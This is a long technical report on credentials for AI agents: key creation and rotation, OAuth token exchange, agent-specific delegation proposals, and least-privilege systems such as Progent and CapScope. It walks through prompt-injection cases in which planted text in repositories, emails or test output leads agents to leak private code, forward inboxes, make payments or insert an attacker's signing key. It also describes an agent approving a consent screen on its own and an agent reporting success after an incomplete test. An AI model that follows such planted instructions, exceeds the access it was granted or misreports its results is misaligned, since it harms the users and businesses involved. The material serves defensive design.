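Two other proposals address narrower problems. Agent Auth Protocol adds human approval and limits on individual calls (Codemancers, *Agent Auth Protocol*). *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell et al., 2026), whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that a service decide once to trust a platform, then issue access tokens to that platform's agents without an administrator setting up each one. The draft covers agents acting on their own behalf, not for a user, and has no formal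 standing as an internet standard.

Companies can use more than one of these. WorkOS is a provider in Stripe Projects, and Lumar lists Cloudflare among the companies named as agent providers for auth.md.

### Why creating a key differs from using one

An API key that an agent creates during a user's open session can keep working after the user has signed out, closed the agent and forgotten the task. If the agent only uses the session itself, for example to read last month's sales, its access can end when the session does.

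Under the rules in Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal key stops working when its user leaves the organization. Keys that belong to a workspace or a service account (an identity that programs use) continue to work even after the organization removes the person who created them.

Keys are also easy to pass on. An agent might write one into a script, and a colleague might copy the script to a second computer. The service would accept requests from both computers.

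New keys often allow more than the task requires, because full access is the easiest setting to choose. Stripe's default secret key permits every action in the account, and most apps and agents use it, according to a Vercel claim reported by Firerun. Elastic, which makes search software, warns that a key created without restrictions can access everything its owner can. That key keeps the privileges its owner had when the key was created, so reducing the owner's access later would not reduce the key's.

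Creating a key can still be safer than letting an agent work in the owner's session. An agent with a separate read-only key can only read, and the owner can revoke that key without disturbing anything else. Stripe recommends restricted keys for AI agents for this reason. The benefit depends on someone choosing narrow permissions and an expiry date. If an agent creates the key on its own during a task, the user may never see those settings.

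### A sales report and a key that lasts a year

Leila runs an online shop and asks an agent for last month's sales report. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Leila approves one sign-in to her payments service, and the report takes ten minutes.
- The service lets a signed-in user create a key without proving their identity again.
- A new key has full access and no expiry date unless someone changes the settings.
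- The agent creates a key to download the figures and saves it in a file for next time.
- Nobody revokes the key.

Nobody in this example is acting maliciously. The agent could have read the figures on the page, but downloading them with a key is quicker and more reliable. Leila gets her report. When the session ends, her password manager deletes the copy of the password it had prepared for the browser.

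A year later, Leila sends the project folder, with the file still in it, to a contractor who is redesigning her website. The contractor, or anyone else who gets the folder, can now read her customers' records and issue refunds. Changing her password in the meantime might not have helped, because the key works without it.

Leila approved a sign-in for one report, a ten-minute task. Her approval included no mention of a key, and the payments service could not detect that an agent was creating one or determine its purpose. The key has now worked for a year based on that approval.

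The agent could instead have created a key that only reads sales figures and expires after a day.

| What happens | Full-access key with no expiry | Read-only key that expires in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key that afternoon | They can read customer records and issue refunds until someone revokes it | They can read the sales figures until the next day |
| Someone finds the key a year later | It still works | It no longer works |
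| The agent misunderstands an instruction | It could refund customers by mistake | It could download the wrong figures |
| Leila wants another report next month | The agent can use the saved key | The agent needs a new key, and Leila may have to approve another sign-in |

The last row shows why long-lived keys are tempting. If Leila had asked for a report every month, a longer-lived key would have been reasonable, but it would still have needed only read access. Vercel advertises its tool with almost the same example, an agent that writes a daily revenue report and can only read charges.

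The one-day key also lasts longer than it needs to. The task takes ten minutes, so a one-hour key would have been enough. A thief who acted quickly could read every sale within the day.

### What services do to limit key creation

In Elastic, only a user can create an API key that has privileges. A key created with another API key can't have any privileges, so someone who steals a key can't use it to make a second working key and keep access after the owner revokes the first.

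Elastic also prevents users from giving a key more access than they have. In one of its examples, a key for a read-only program expires after 30 days and can read only data sets whose names begin with "customer-". An unrestricted key for development work expires after one day. However, if a developer edits a key and submits an empty list of privileges, the key gets all of its owner's privileges.

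None of this would have restrained Leila's agent, because it was acting as a signed-in user. GitHub's *Sudo mode* describes a check for that situation. GitHub asks signed-in users to authenticate again before they create a personal access token, add a key for remote access or authorize an outside application. At Leila's payments service, a check like this would have interrupted the agent and given her a chance to ask why it was creating a key. The check is weaker if software can answer it for the agent, as a password manager might if the user's approval covers the whole task.

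Anthropic lets users create API keys only in its web console, not through a program. Administrators can use the Admin API to list existing keys, rename them and change their status. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on the rule gave "security reasons" for it. The rule makes a stolen administrator's key less useful to an attacker. An agent that controls a browser could still reach the console if its user had signed in with permission to manage keys.

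AWS largely lets its customers decide who can create access keys. Administrators can create, disable and delete keys for other users in the account, according to AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys*. Ordinary users can create keys for themselves only if an administrator has given them permission, as AWS's *How IAM users can manage their own access keys* explains. A company can therefore run an agent under an identity that cannot create keys. An agent with an administrator's rights would be much harder to control, because it could create a key for an employee's user, and the log would attribute whatever the agent did with that key to the employee.

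An expiry date would have been the simplest protection for Leila, but services don't apply them consistently. AWS access keys are long-term credentials, and AWS advises customers to use temporary ones where they can. Anthropic's keys can be issued without an expiry date. Stripe's Provisioning API omits the expiry field when the provider hasn't set a limit, so a platform that relies on that field to clean up old keys would miss some of the longest-lived ones.

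### How to rotate a key

Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one, which limits how long a stolen copy remains useful. Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* applies to AWS keys. An owner who learns of a leak should rotate the credential without waiting for the next scheduled date. Stripe tells users who accidentally add a credentials file to their project's version history to rotate those credentials immediately.

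Rotating a key is difficult because programs may be using the old one during the change. Ilac, a manager at AWS, describes a procedure that keeps both keys active until the new one is confirmed to work. If an agent stops partway through, the resulting problem depends on which stage it had reached.

| Step | What the agent does | If the agent stops after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create | Makes a second key while the old one still works | Two keys work, and the new secret may be lost if the agent didn't save it |
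| 2. Distribute | Gives the new key to every program that used the old one | The programs should run, but nobody has checked, and any stolen copy of the old key still works |
| 3. Test | Confirms that each program works with the new key | The programs run, but a stolen copy of the old key still works |
| 4. Disable | Makes the old key inactive, then tests again | Any program that the agent missed stops working, but an administrator can reactivate the old key |
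| 5. Delete | Removes the old key permanently | The rotation is complete |

A rotation that stops after the third step looks finished to a user who checks the website, because every program already runs on the new key. But if the key was rotated because it had leaked, the rotation has achieved nothing yet, since the old key still works.

The agent disables the old key before deleting it so that mistakes can be reversed. According to AWS's *update-access-key*, programs can no longer use an inactive key, but someone can switch it back on. Suppose a company's invoicing program runs only on the last day of the month and still has the old key. The agent's tests on the 12th would pass, and the fault would appear on the 31st. If the agent has only disabled the key, an administrator can restore it in a minute. Tenable's procedure includes checking when the old key was last used, which could reveal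 a forgotten program before it fails.

An interrupted rotation can also block the next attempt. AWS allows each user at most two access keys. If an agent creates the second key and crashes before saving the secret, the user has one key in service and one that nobody can use. The next agent can't create another until it deletes one of the two, and if it deletes the one in service, every program that depends on that key stops working.

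#### Tools that rotate in one command

Stripe Projects reduces part of the procedure to a single command. According to Stripe's *projects rotate*, the command generates new credentials at the provider and updates the project's vault. The tool can then refresh the .env file on the developer's computer, but the developer has to update the credentials separately at the company that hosts the live website.

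Yip describes E2B's version of the command as issuing a new key and revoking the old one in one step. If another provider did the same with the key to Sam's database, his public booking site would fail until someone gave it the new key. The copy on his own computer would work, so an agent that tested only that copy would report success.

Vercel keeps the old Stripe key valid for up to 24 hours after a rotation so that programs have time to switch to the new one. A thief who already has the old key can also keep using it during that time. The delay is sensible for a routine rotation, but after a leak the owner may prefer to disable the old key at once and accept that some programs will fail.

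A rotation request to Stripe's Provisioning API returns "complete", "errored" or "pending". If it returns "pending", the platform has no reliable way to find out later whether the rotation finished. Stripe tells platforms not to resend the request and to mark the case for review. Agents often retry after an unclear result, which here could start a second rotation while the first was still running.

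A service's key may still work after the service is deleted, so deleting the service does not replace rotating the key. Stripe tells platforms to confirm with the provider that it has cancelled the old credentials after a resource is removed, rather than assume so.

#### Keys that nobody knows about

Rotation misses any key that nobody has listed. If Leila's payments service urged its customers to rotate their keys, she could replace the one her website uses and overlook the agent's key. To find it, she would have to look through all the keys on her account and work out what each one was for. AWS administrators can list the users who have access keys, and Anthropic's Admin API shows each key's expiry date, if it has one. The purpose of a key named "sales report, March" would be much easier to identify than that of one named "key 4".

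#### Who should hold the right to rotate

Lane argues in his title that key rotation needs an API, since a procedure that requires a person to use a dashboard works poorly for agents. But an agent that can rotate keys can usually also create them, which Elastic, GitHub and Anthropic restrict. Letting a maintenance agent create keys for the sake of security would make it one of the company's most attractive targets for attackers.

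Anthropic's rules suggest one way to divide the work between a person and an agent. The person creates the new key in the console and chooses its limits. The agent can then distribute the key, test the programs that use it and deactivate the old key through the Admin API. A hijacked agent could cause an outage by deactivating keys still in use, but it could not create a new key through the API.

Short-lived credentials avoid much of the problem. Ilac notes that programs running on AWS servers can use temporary credentials, which expire and renew automatically. Developers of these programs have no long-term key to rotate, and a copy of a temporary credential left in an old project folder soon stops working.

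## How can a user delegate access without sharing a password or key?

The main way is OAuth, the standard behind many of the access tokens described earlier. OAuth predates AI agents, and much current work on it concerns how a token should identify the agent as well as the user.

### One sign-in with OAuth

Suppose Maria asks an agent to find a free week for a holiday, and her calendar service supports OAuth. The agent's application requests access by sending her browser to the calendar company's sign-in page. The request identifies the application and lists the scopes, in this case permission to read events but not change them.

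Maria signs in on that page, then sees a consent screen with the application's name and a description of each scope. If she approves, the company sends her browser back to the application with a one-time code. The application contacts the company directly and exchanges the code for an access token, so the token doesn't have to enter the agent's context.

The application attaches the token to every request it makes for the agent. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this service, and that its scope covers the requested action. The service lets the agent read June's events but rejects a request to delete one, even if the agent has a good reason for making it.

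Maria can later remove the application on her account's settings page, and the company will then refuse to issue it new tokens. A token the application already holds may keep working until it expires, because some services check only the token and don't look up whether the user has withdrawn access. Removing the application doesn't affect her password or her other applications.

OAuth's designers wanted an application to keep its access while the user was offline, as South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. An agent can therefore work overnight with access the user has already approved, but it can't get new access approved while the user is away. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application calls one service. If Maria's agent discovers at 3 a.m. that it also needs to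 read her email, it has to wait for her. CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an agent running on one machine send the request to the user's phone, but the agent still has to wait until Maria answers.

If an agent controls Maria's browser and she is already signed in to her calendar, the agent may be able to open the consent screen and press the approve button itself, without waiting for her. The calendar company would record this as Maria's approval.

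### A token that names the person and the agent

An application can also trade one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the procedure in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693 and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The application sends a subject token, which represents Maria, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The authorization server, the software that issues tokens, checks both and can return a new token that names them both. Its contents might look like this:

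```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "scope": "events.read",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. Maria is the subject ("sub"), the person whose access the token carries. Its scope permits only reading events, and it expires ("exp") at noon UTC on 5 December 2026, written as a count of seconds since 1970. The "act" field identifies the agent as the actor. Issuers typically sign such tokens, so an agent that edited the scope would invalidate the signature.

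The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token can name only Maria, and the calendar service cannot distinguish her from the agent. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and they call it delegation when the token names both Maria and the agent. The authorization server determines which kind to issue, so an application that sends both tokens may still receive a token that names only Maria.

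Another field, "may_act", in Maria's original token identifies the agent allowed to act for her. The authorization server can then refuse a different agent that presents the same token. The standard also warns that if a server doesn't check which application is making the request, anyone who steals a token could exchange it for others.

An exchange can narrow access. In the standard's main example, a website receives a user's token and exchanges it for one meant for a single internal service that lasts one minute. The two tokens are then independent, so revoking the first does not automatically revoke the second. If the agent gets a one-hour token at 9:55 and Maria withdraws her approval at 10:00, the agent may still be able to read her calendar until 10:55.

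### Acting as the user, for the user or under its own identity

*AI Identity* argues that developers who apply OAuth to agents without modifying it end up either replaying the user's token or giving the agent a broad API key. Both make it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

| How the agent acts | What the service's log shows | How to stop the agent | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the user, with her password, her session or a token that names only her | Maria | End her sessions, change her password or revoke the token, which may interrupt her own work | Maria, even for actions she never requested |
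| On the user's behalf, with a token that names both | Maria and the agent | Revoke the agent's access and leave hers alone | An investigator can see that the agent acted, and can ask what Maria told it to do |
| Under its own identity, with an account of its own | The agent | Disable its account, which stops it for everyone it serves | The agent's owner, unless a separate record shows who made the request |

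The first arrangement can cause harm even when nobody misuses the account. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it skips the video and produces a diagnosis with a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had been able to identify the agent as text-only, it could have asked a person to review the video.

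Giving an agent its own identity works well for tasks that belong to no particular person, such as a nightly backup, but it is riskier when many people give the agent instructions. Suppose a company's agent can open the payroll system because the finance team needs it to. A trainee who asks the same agent for a summary of salaries might get one, since the payroll system checks only the agent's permissions. A token that also identified the trainee would let the system deny the request.

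As with a proxy's log, even a record that names both Maria and the agent doesn't show whether she asked for the action.

### Proposals designed for agents

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. Maria would sign in to an identity provider and register her agent there, or the agent's vendor could register it for her in the background. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying her and one identifying the agent. The agent's token could also describe what the agent can and cannot do, which would have helped the telemedicine portal. The delegation token could include an expiry time, a summary of the agent's goal and a web address where services can check whether Maria has revoked the token.

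South and colleagues recommend setting an agent's limits by resource, such as a folder or database, because ordinary software can enforce those rules reliably. Judging whether a step belongs to a task like drafting a financial report is much harder for software. In one of their examples, a user writes that an agent may use the "projectAlpha" folders but none of the financial ones. A language model converts the sentence into formal rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. If the model misses a financial folder and the user doesn't notice, the system will enforce the wrong rule.

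#### Session keys for websites

In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) replace the website password with a temporary key. The user asks a separate authorization service to create a key for an agent with a chosen level of trust. The service gives the user only the key's identifier, which the user passes to the agent. The agent then collects the key, which the service releases only once.

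To sign in, the agent must prove that it holds the key. The website displays a random number, and the agent combines it with the key in a calculation and submits the result. The website gets the key from the authorization service and repeats the calculation. If the results match, it lets the agent in and shows it only the data the user has allowed.

In Kim and Kim's sample settings, a high-trust agent can work for two hours after its first access, a medium-trust agent for one hour and a low-trust agent for five minutes. Each key also has a final deadline, from six hours for low trust to a day for high trust. The agent holds the key, so a hijacked agent could leak it, but the copy would soon stop working.

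The main obstacle is that websites would have to adopt the scheme. Kim and Kim built their own site to demonstrate it. In an earlier case study of online shops, they found no standard way for a customer to authorize an agent to buy things.

#### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent never holds the key. A separate program keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, such as a computer's security chip, and the keys cannot leave it. To sign in, the agent requests a signature from this program. The software that runs the agent supplies the address of the connected site, so a model deceived by a fake site cannot obtain a signature for the real one.

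The agent cannot use a key until a person has signed a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists:

- the services and actions it permits
- the actions that need a new approval each time
- whether the agent may hand work to another agent
- when the permission expires

Suppose Sam, the developer from the earlier example, signs a mandate that lets a coding agent change one repository for a week but requires approval to publish a package. The agent can make its changes without interrupting him. When it tries to publish, his phone shows a summary, and his approval covers only that action. If the agent tries to change a second repository, the program blocks it.

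Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents. In one, from 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any program could read the tokens and keys on disk. Ganesan concludes that the Agent Authenticator would have blocked this attack because the keys would not have been on the disk. The reasoning is sound for services that accept the new keys. But the comparison is a judgement based on incident reports, since Ganesan has not yet built or tested a full version.

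The design also has weak points that Ganesan acknowledges. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so the design relies on a software check, which an attacker with administrator rights could defeat. People may also approve requests on their phones without reading them. A planted instruction could still make the agent misuse any service its mandate permits.

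### Where the standards stand

Token exchange is an established standard, but most of the work specific to agents is still in draft. Ganesan's paper describes several of the main efforts as of November 2026.

| Project | Organization | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | IETF working group | Combines existing standards to identify and authorize agents, treating them as a kind of program | Draft |
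| ID-JAG | IETF | Lets a company's identity provider decide which applications an agent may reach | Draft, though identity providers and MCP already use it |
| AAuth | Proposal submitted to the IETF | Gives each agent its own key, with which it signs every request | Draft |
| Shared Signals | OpenID Foundation | Lets services notify each other of events such as a revoked session | Final since 2025 |
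| Software and AI agent identity | NIST | Studies how organizations can identify and authorize agents | Concept paper and summary of comments published |
| Agentic authentication and delegation | FIDO Alliance, which develops passkey standards | Covers purchases that agents make for people | Working groups formed |

Companies can use ID-JAG to control which MCP servers their employees' agents reach. MCP relies on OAuth tokens, which by default are bearer tokens that work for anyone who holds a copy. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a key held by the application, so a thief would need both. MCP limits what an agent can do with a token but does not specify where the application should keep its keys.

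Developers also lack an agreed way to name an agent in a token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards don't represent the actor consistently across common token types, or classify it as, for example, a person or a program. Companies therefore invent their own conventions, and one company's service may be unable to interpret another's tokens.

McGuinness proposes that every such token separately identify the registered application, the person who gave permission and the actor using it. If a million people run agents through the same application, the registration would identify the product they all use, but an investigator would want to know which agent sent a particular request. McGuinness submitted the draft as an individual in April 2026, and that version was due to expire on 1 November.

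### Scopes are often too broad

A service's developers choose its scopes in advance, and each scope usually covers a large category of data. An email service might let Maria grant permission to read all her messages but not to read only the confirmation from her hotel. If her agent needs that one message, she has to grant access to years of correspondence or find the message herself.

In a 2025 incident that Ganesan reviews, instructions planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. The agent could do this because its token covered every repository its user could reach. An expiry time would not have helped, because the agent's access was still valid when it copied the material. A mandate limited to the public repository would have blocked access to the private ones, but a user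 who needed the agent to work on both might have included both in the mandate.

Combining requests in one token makes the problem worse. According to Jones and colleagues, a token requested for several scopes at several services effectively carries each of those scopes at every one of the services. Suppose Maria's agent needs to read her email and write to her calendar, and both services name their scopes "read" and "write". If the agent requests a single token for both jobs, it gets four permissions when it needs two, and one of the extra two may let it send email as Maria. Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

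### Each sub-agent lengthens the chain

Maria's travel agent might pass the flight search to a second agent, which asks a third to choose seats. With token exchange, the airline could receive a token that names Maria as the subject and the third agent as the current actor, with the first two agents listed in a nested history of earlier actors. Under the standard, the airline must ignore that history when deciding whether to allow the request. Even if it distrusted the second agent and saw its name in the token, it could not refuse the request for that reason without violating the standard.

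A later proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require services to validate the whole delegation chain. A service could limit the chain's length, and each agent could pass on only the permissions it had. Ganesan's mandates follow a similar rule. An agent allowed to use two services until Friday could let another agent use one of them until Wednesday, but could not add a third service or extend the deadline.

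Services would also need to agree on how to check a chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the token-exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain across several exchanges. Their draft defines six ways to do this, some of which reveal only part of the chain or only the current actor. Partial disclosure protects privacy, since the airline could see from a full chain which other companies Maria's agents use, but it also leaves the airline with less to check.

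Revoking access takes longer as the chain of agents grows. If Maria revokes the first agent's access, the tokens that the second and third agents obtained by exchange may remain valid. The companies that issued those tokens could use Shared Signals to notify one another of the revocation if they all support it, but a seat-selection agent might finish its work before the message arrives.

### Many services and companies still use shared keys

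These methods don't help when a service accepts only an API key. Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix. Astrix found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The figures don't show how many people used each server, so a few popular servers with OAuth could account for much of the traffic.

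Companies also share keys between agents and other software. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, software architects and executives by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs. Three in ten respondents said their organizations let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. About a third of the companies gave every agent its own identity.

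A shared key causes the same problems as letting an agent act under the user's name. If a company's agent and its invoicing program use the same key, the service's log does not show which of them made a request, and the company cannot revoke the agent's access without also stopping its invoices.

Among companies that described themselves as API-first, meaning that they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that were not API-first at all. The API-first companies were nevertheless more likely to keep a list of their agents and to give each one an identity. Pogorelec's explanation is that API-first companies run many more agents and so have more opportunities to share a key. Postman cautions that the survey shows only a correlation and that the API-first group included more executives, who may not know what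 their teams do every day.

Few of the companies surveyed had planned for an agent's access to end. Fewer than a quarter kept a list of the agents they ran, and only 9% had a process for retiring one.

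## What does least privilege require when an agent holds the access?

Least privilege dates from when many people shared one large computer. Saltzer's *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), a memo about an early operating system, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule its usual wording: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone investigates a misuse.

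Two of their other principles matter for agents. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, and it should check every access to every object. Refusing by default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

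By 1973, Saltzer had found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with what a program needed to do. Programmers mostly violated it for short-term convenience. Agents create such a conflict because people use them for work that nobody has planned in detail.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there.

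The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer, who could not overwrite the billing file directly, named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped customers with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

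### Authority that travels with the request

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket, for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to give it a ticket for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no ticket for it, so typing its name would not make the compiler overwrite it.

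Tymshare's operating system checked what the program making the request was allowed to do. With capabilities, each request carries its own authority, so the system doesn't have to work out whose rights apply. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

An agent that follows planted instructions resembles Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked it only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It cannot detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email,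 just as the operating system could not detect that the compiler was writing a customer's output.

Capabilities solve the agent's problem less fully than they solved the compiler's. The customer at Tymshare would have needed a capability for the billing file. The stranger who sends the email doesn't need one for payments, because the agent may already hold it, and the stranger only has to plant text that gets the agent to use it. The protection works if the agent that reads the email has no capability for payments, so a developer has to divide access between agents as well as limit the total.

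### One GitHub token and about 40 tools

The amount of access an agent needs can change with every task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. An older type of access token with the broad "repo" scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. These tools work in every repository the user can access.

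An agent asked to summarize the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools in that repository. A token restricted to reading there would have prevented the 2025 incident in which planted instructions led an agent to publish private material. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user can issue a new token each time or leave a broad one in place. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically leave broad access in place, giving an agent a fixed set of credentials for every task its role might involve.

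Even within one task, it may be unclear at the start what access the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only has to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent then needs to read the inbox and send a Slack message. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

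Both requests for more access arrived in the user's email. Alice's is legitimate because the user told the agent to follow her list, but software with access to only the two emails has trouble telling the requests apart. A fixed set of permissions would either stop the agent from finishing the list or have to cover everything a list might require.

Access can also become excessive when neither the agent nor the task has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that places an order in a queue. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of a market disruption. If the software that submits orders treats the queued order as already approved, it will execute a trade that the current limit forbids. The software therefore has to check the order against the current limit at the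 moment of the trade.

A task may also have more than one "least" set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out. An agent looking for a plumber's phone number, for instance, could search either the user's contacts or last year's emails. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to judge which is less sensitive.

### Five levels at which to narrow access

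Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels. Suppose Leila, the shop owner, asks an agent to refund a customer whose $40 vase arrived broken.

| Level | What the limit controls | Example for Leila's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Which tools the agent has at all | It can look up orders and issue refunds, but has no tool for changing the shop's bank account |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | It cannot issue a refund while it is still reading the complaint |
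| Arguments | Which values the agent may give the tool | It can refund this order only, up to $40, to the card that paid |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | The order lookup returns the item and price but leaves out the customer's address |
| Sub-agents | What a helper receives | A sub-agent that reads the complaint cannot issue refunds |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these to set up, but it does little to limit how the agent uses the tools its task requires. Leila's agent needs the refund tool, and without a limit on the tool's arguments, it could also refund $4,000 on another order.

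Developers often have to add that limit themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values the model supplies are authorized. In a test with a simulated payments service, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. It would have rejected a badly formed account number, but this one was well formed. Adding a check against a list of verified accounts blocked the same call.

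Limits on individual tools also miss harmful combinations. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send an email, but it should not do one straight after the other. Surapani and colleagues add that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone.

### Systems that narrow access by task

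#### MiniScope and the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions for each request from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. It sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It groups tools by scope and treats a scope that gives access to more tools as more sensitive. The number of tools is a rough guide to danger, since one tool that deletes a mailbox can do more harm than several that read it.

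In MiniScope, the agent submits a plan listing the tools it intends to use. MiniScope finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan, asks the user for any scope not yet granted, and blocks calls outside the granted scopes. The calculation is exact, but it depends on the agent's plan. If planted text has added a step to the plan, the set will cover that step too, and the user has to notice it in the request.

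Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions in place of MiniScope, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope also identified six real connectors that asked for more access than they needed. It cannot make scopes narrower than the services define them, so a misled agent can still misuse anything a granted scope allows.

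#### Progent and rules that tighten automatically

Progent limits the arguments an agent can pass to its tools. For the to-do list from Alice, a language model writes an initial rule that lets the agent search only for her email with that subject. As the agent gets more information, the model proposes new rules. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, for example, a new rule can restrict Slack messages to that recipient.

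Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules mathematically. If the new rules only remove permissions, Progent applies them immediately. If they add any, the change requires approval. A planted email might deceive the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox, but that rule would add a permission and so require approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

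In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the approval step blocked nothing. The results mostly show how well the language model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools that a human reviewer might well approve too, because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

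*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent because people make mistakes when writing rules by hand and because planted text could loosen the rules during an update. The check on expansions addresses the second problem only if whoever approves them is careful.

#### CapScope and separate permissions for each sub-agent

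*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies Hardy's idea to coding agents that divide their work. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has altered a test file so that its output includes an official-looking instruction to put a new signing key in a source file. The attacker knows that key and could use it to forge logins.

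An access rule for the whole task can't stop poisoned output from leading an agent to replace the key, because the task requires editing source files. CapScope lets only the editing sub-agent write to those files. The sub-agent that reads the poisoned output can run tests but cannot change code, so CapScope blocks the attempt.

CapScope sets access limits before any agent reads the project's contents. A language model uses the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns the prediction into an upper limit on the task's access and gives each sub-agent part of that access. Text that an agent reads later cannot raise the limit.

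Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small repairs in Python, planting instructions in five different places, for a total of 300 runs.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 runs | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of rules per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 runs | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
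| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 runs | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of prohibitions had almost no effect, because it covered obvious dangers such as deleting everything, while the planted instructions involved ordinary-looking actions inside the project. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in prohibitions.

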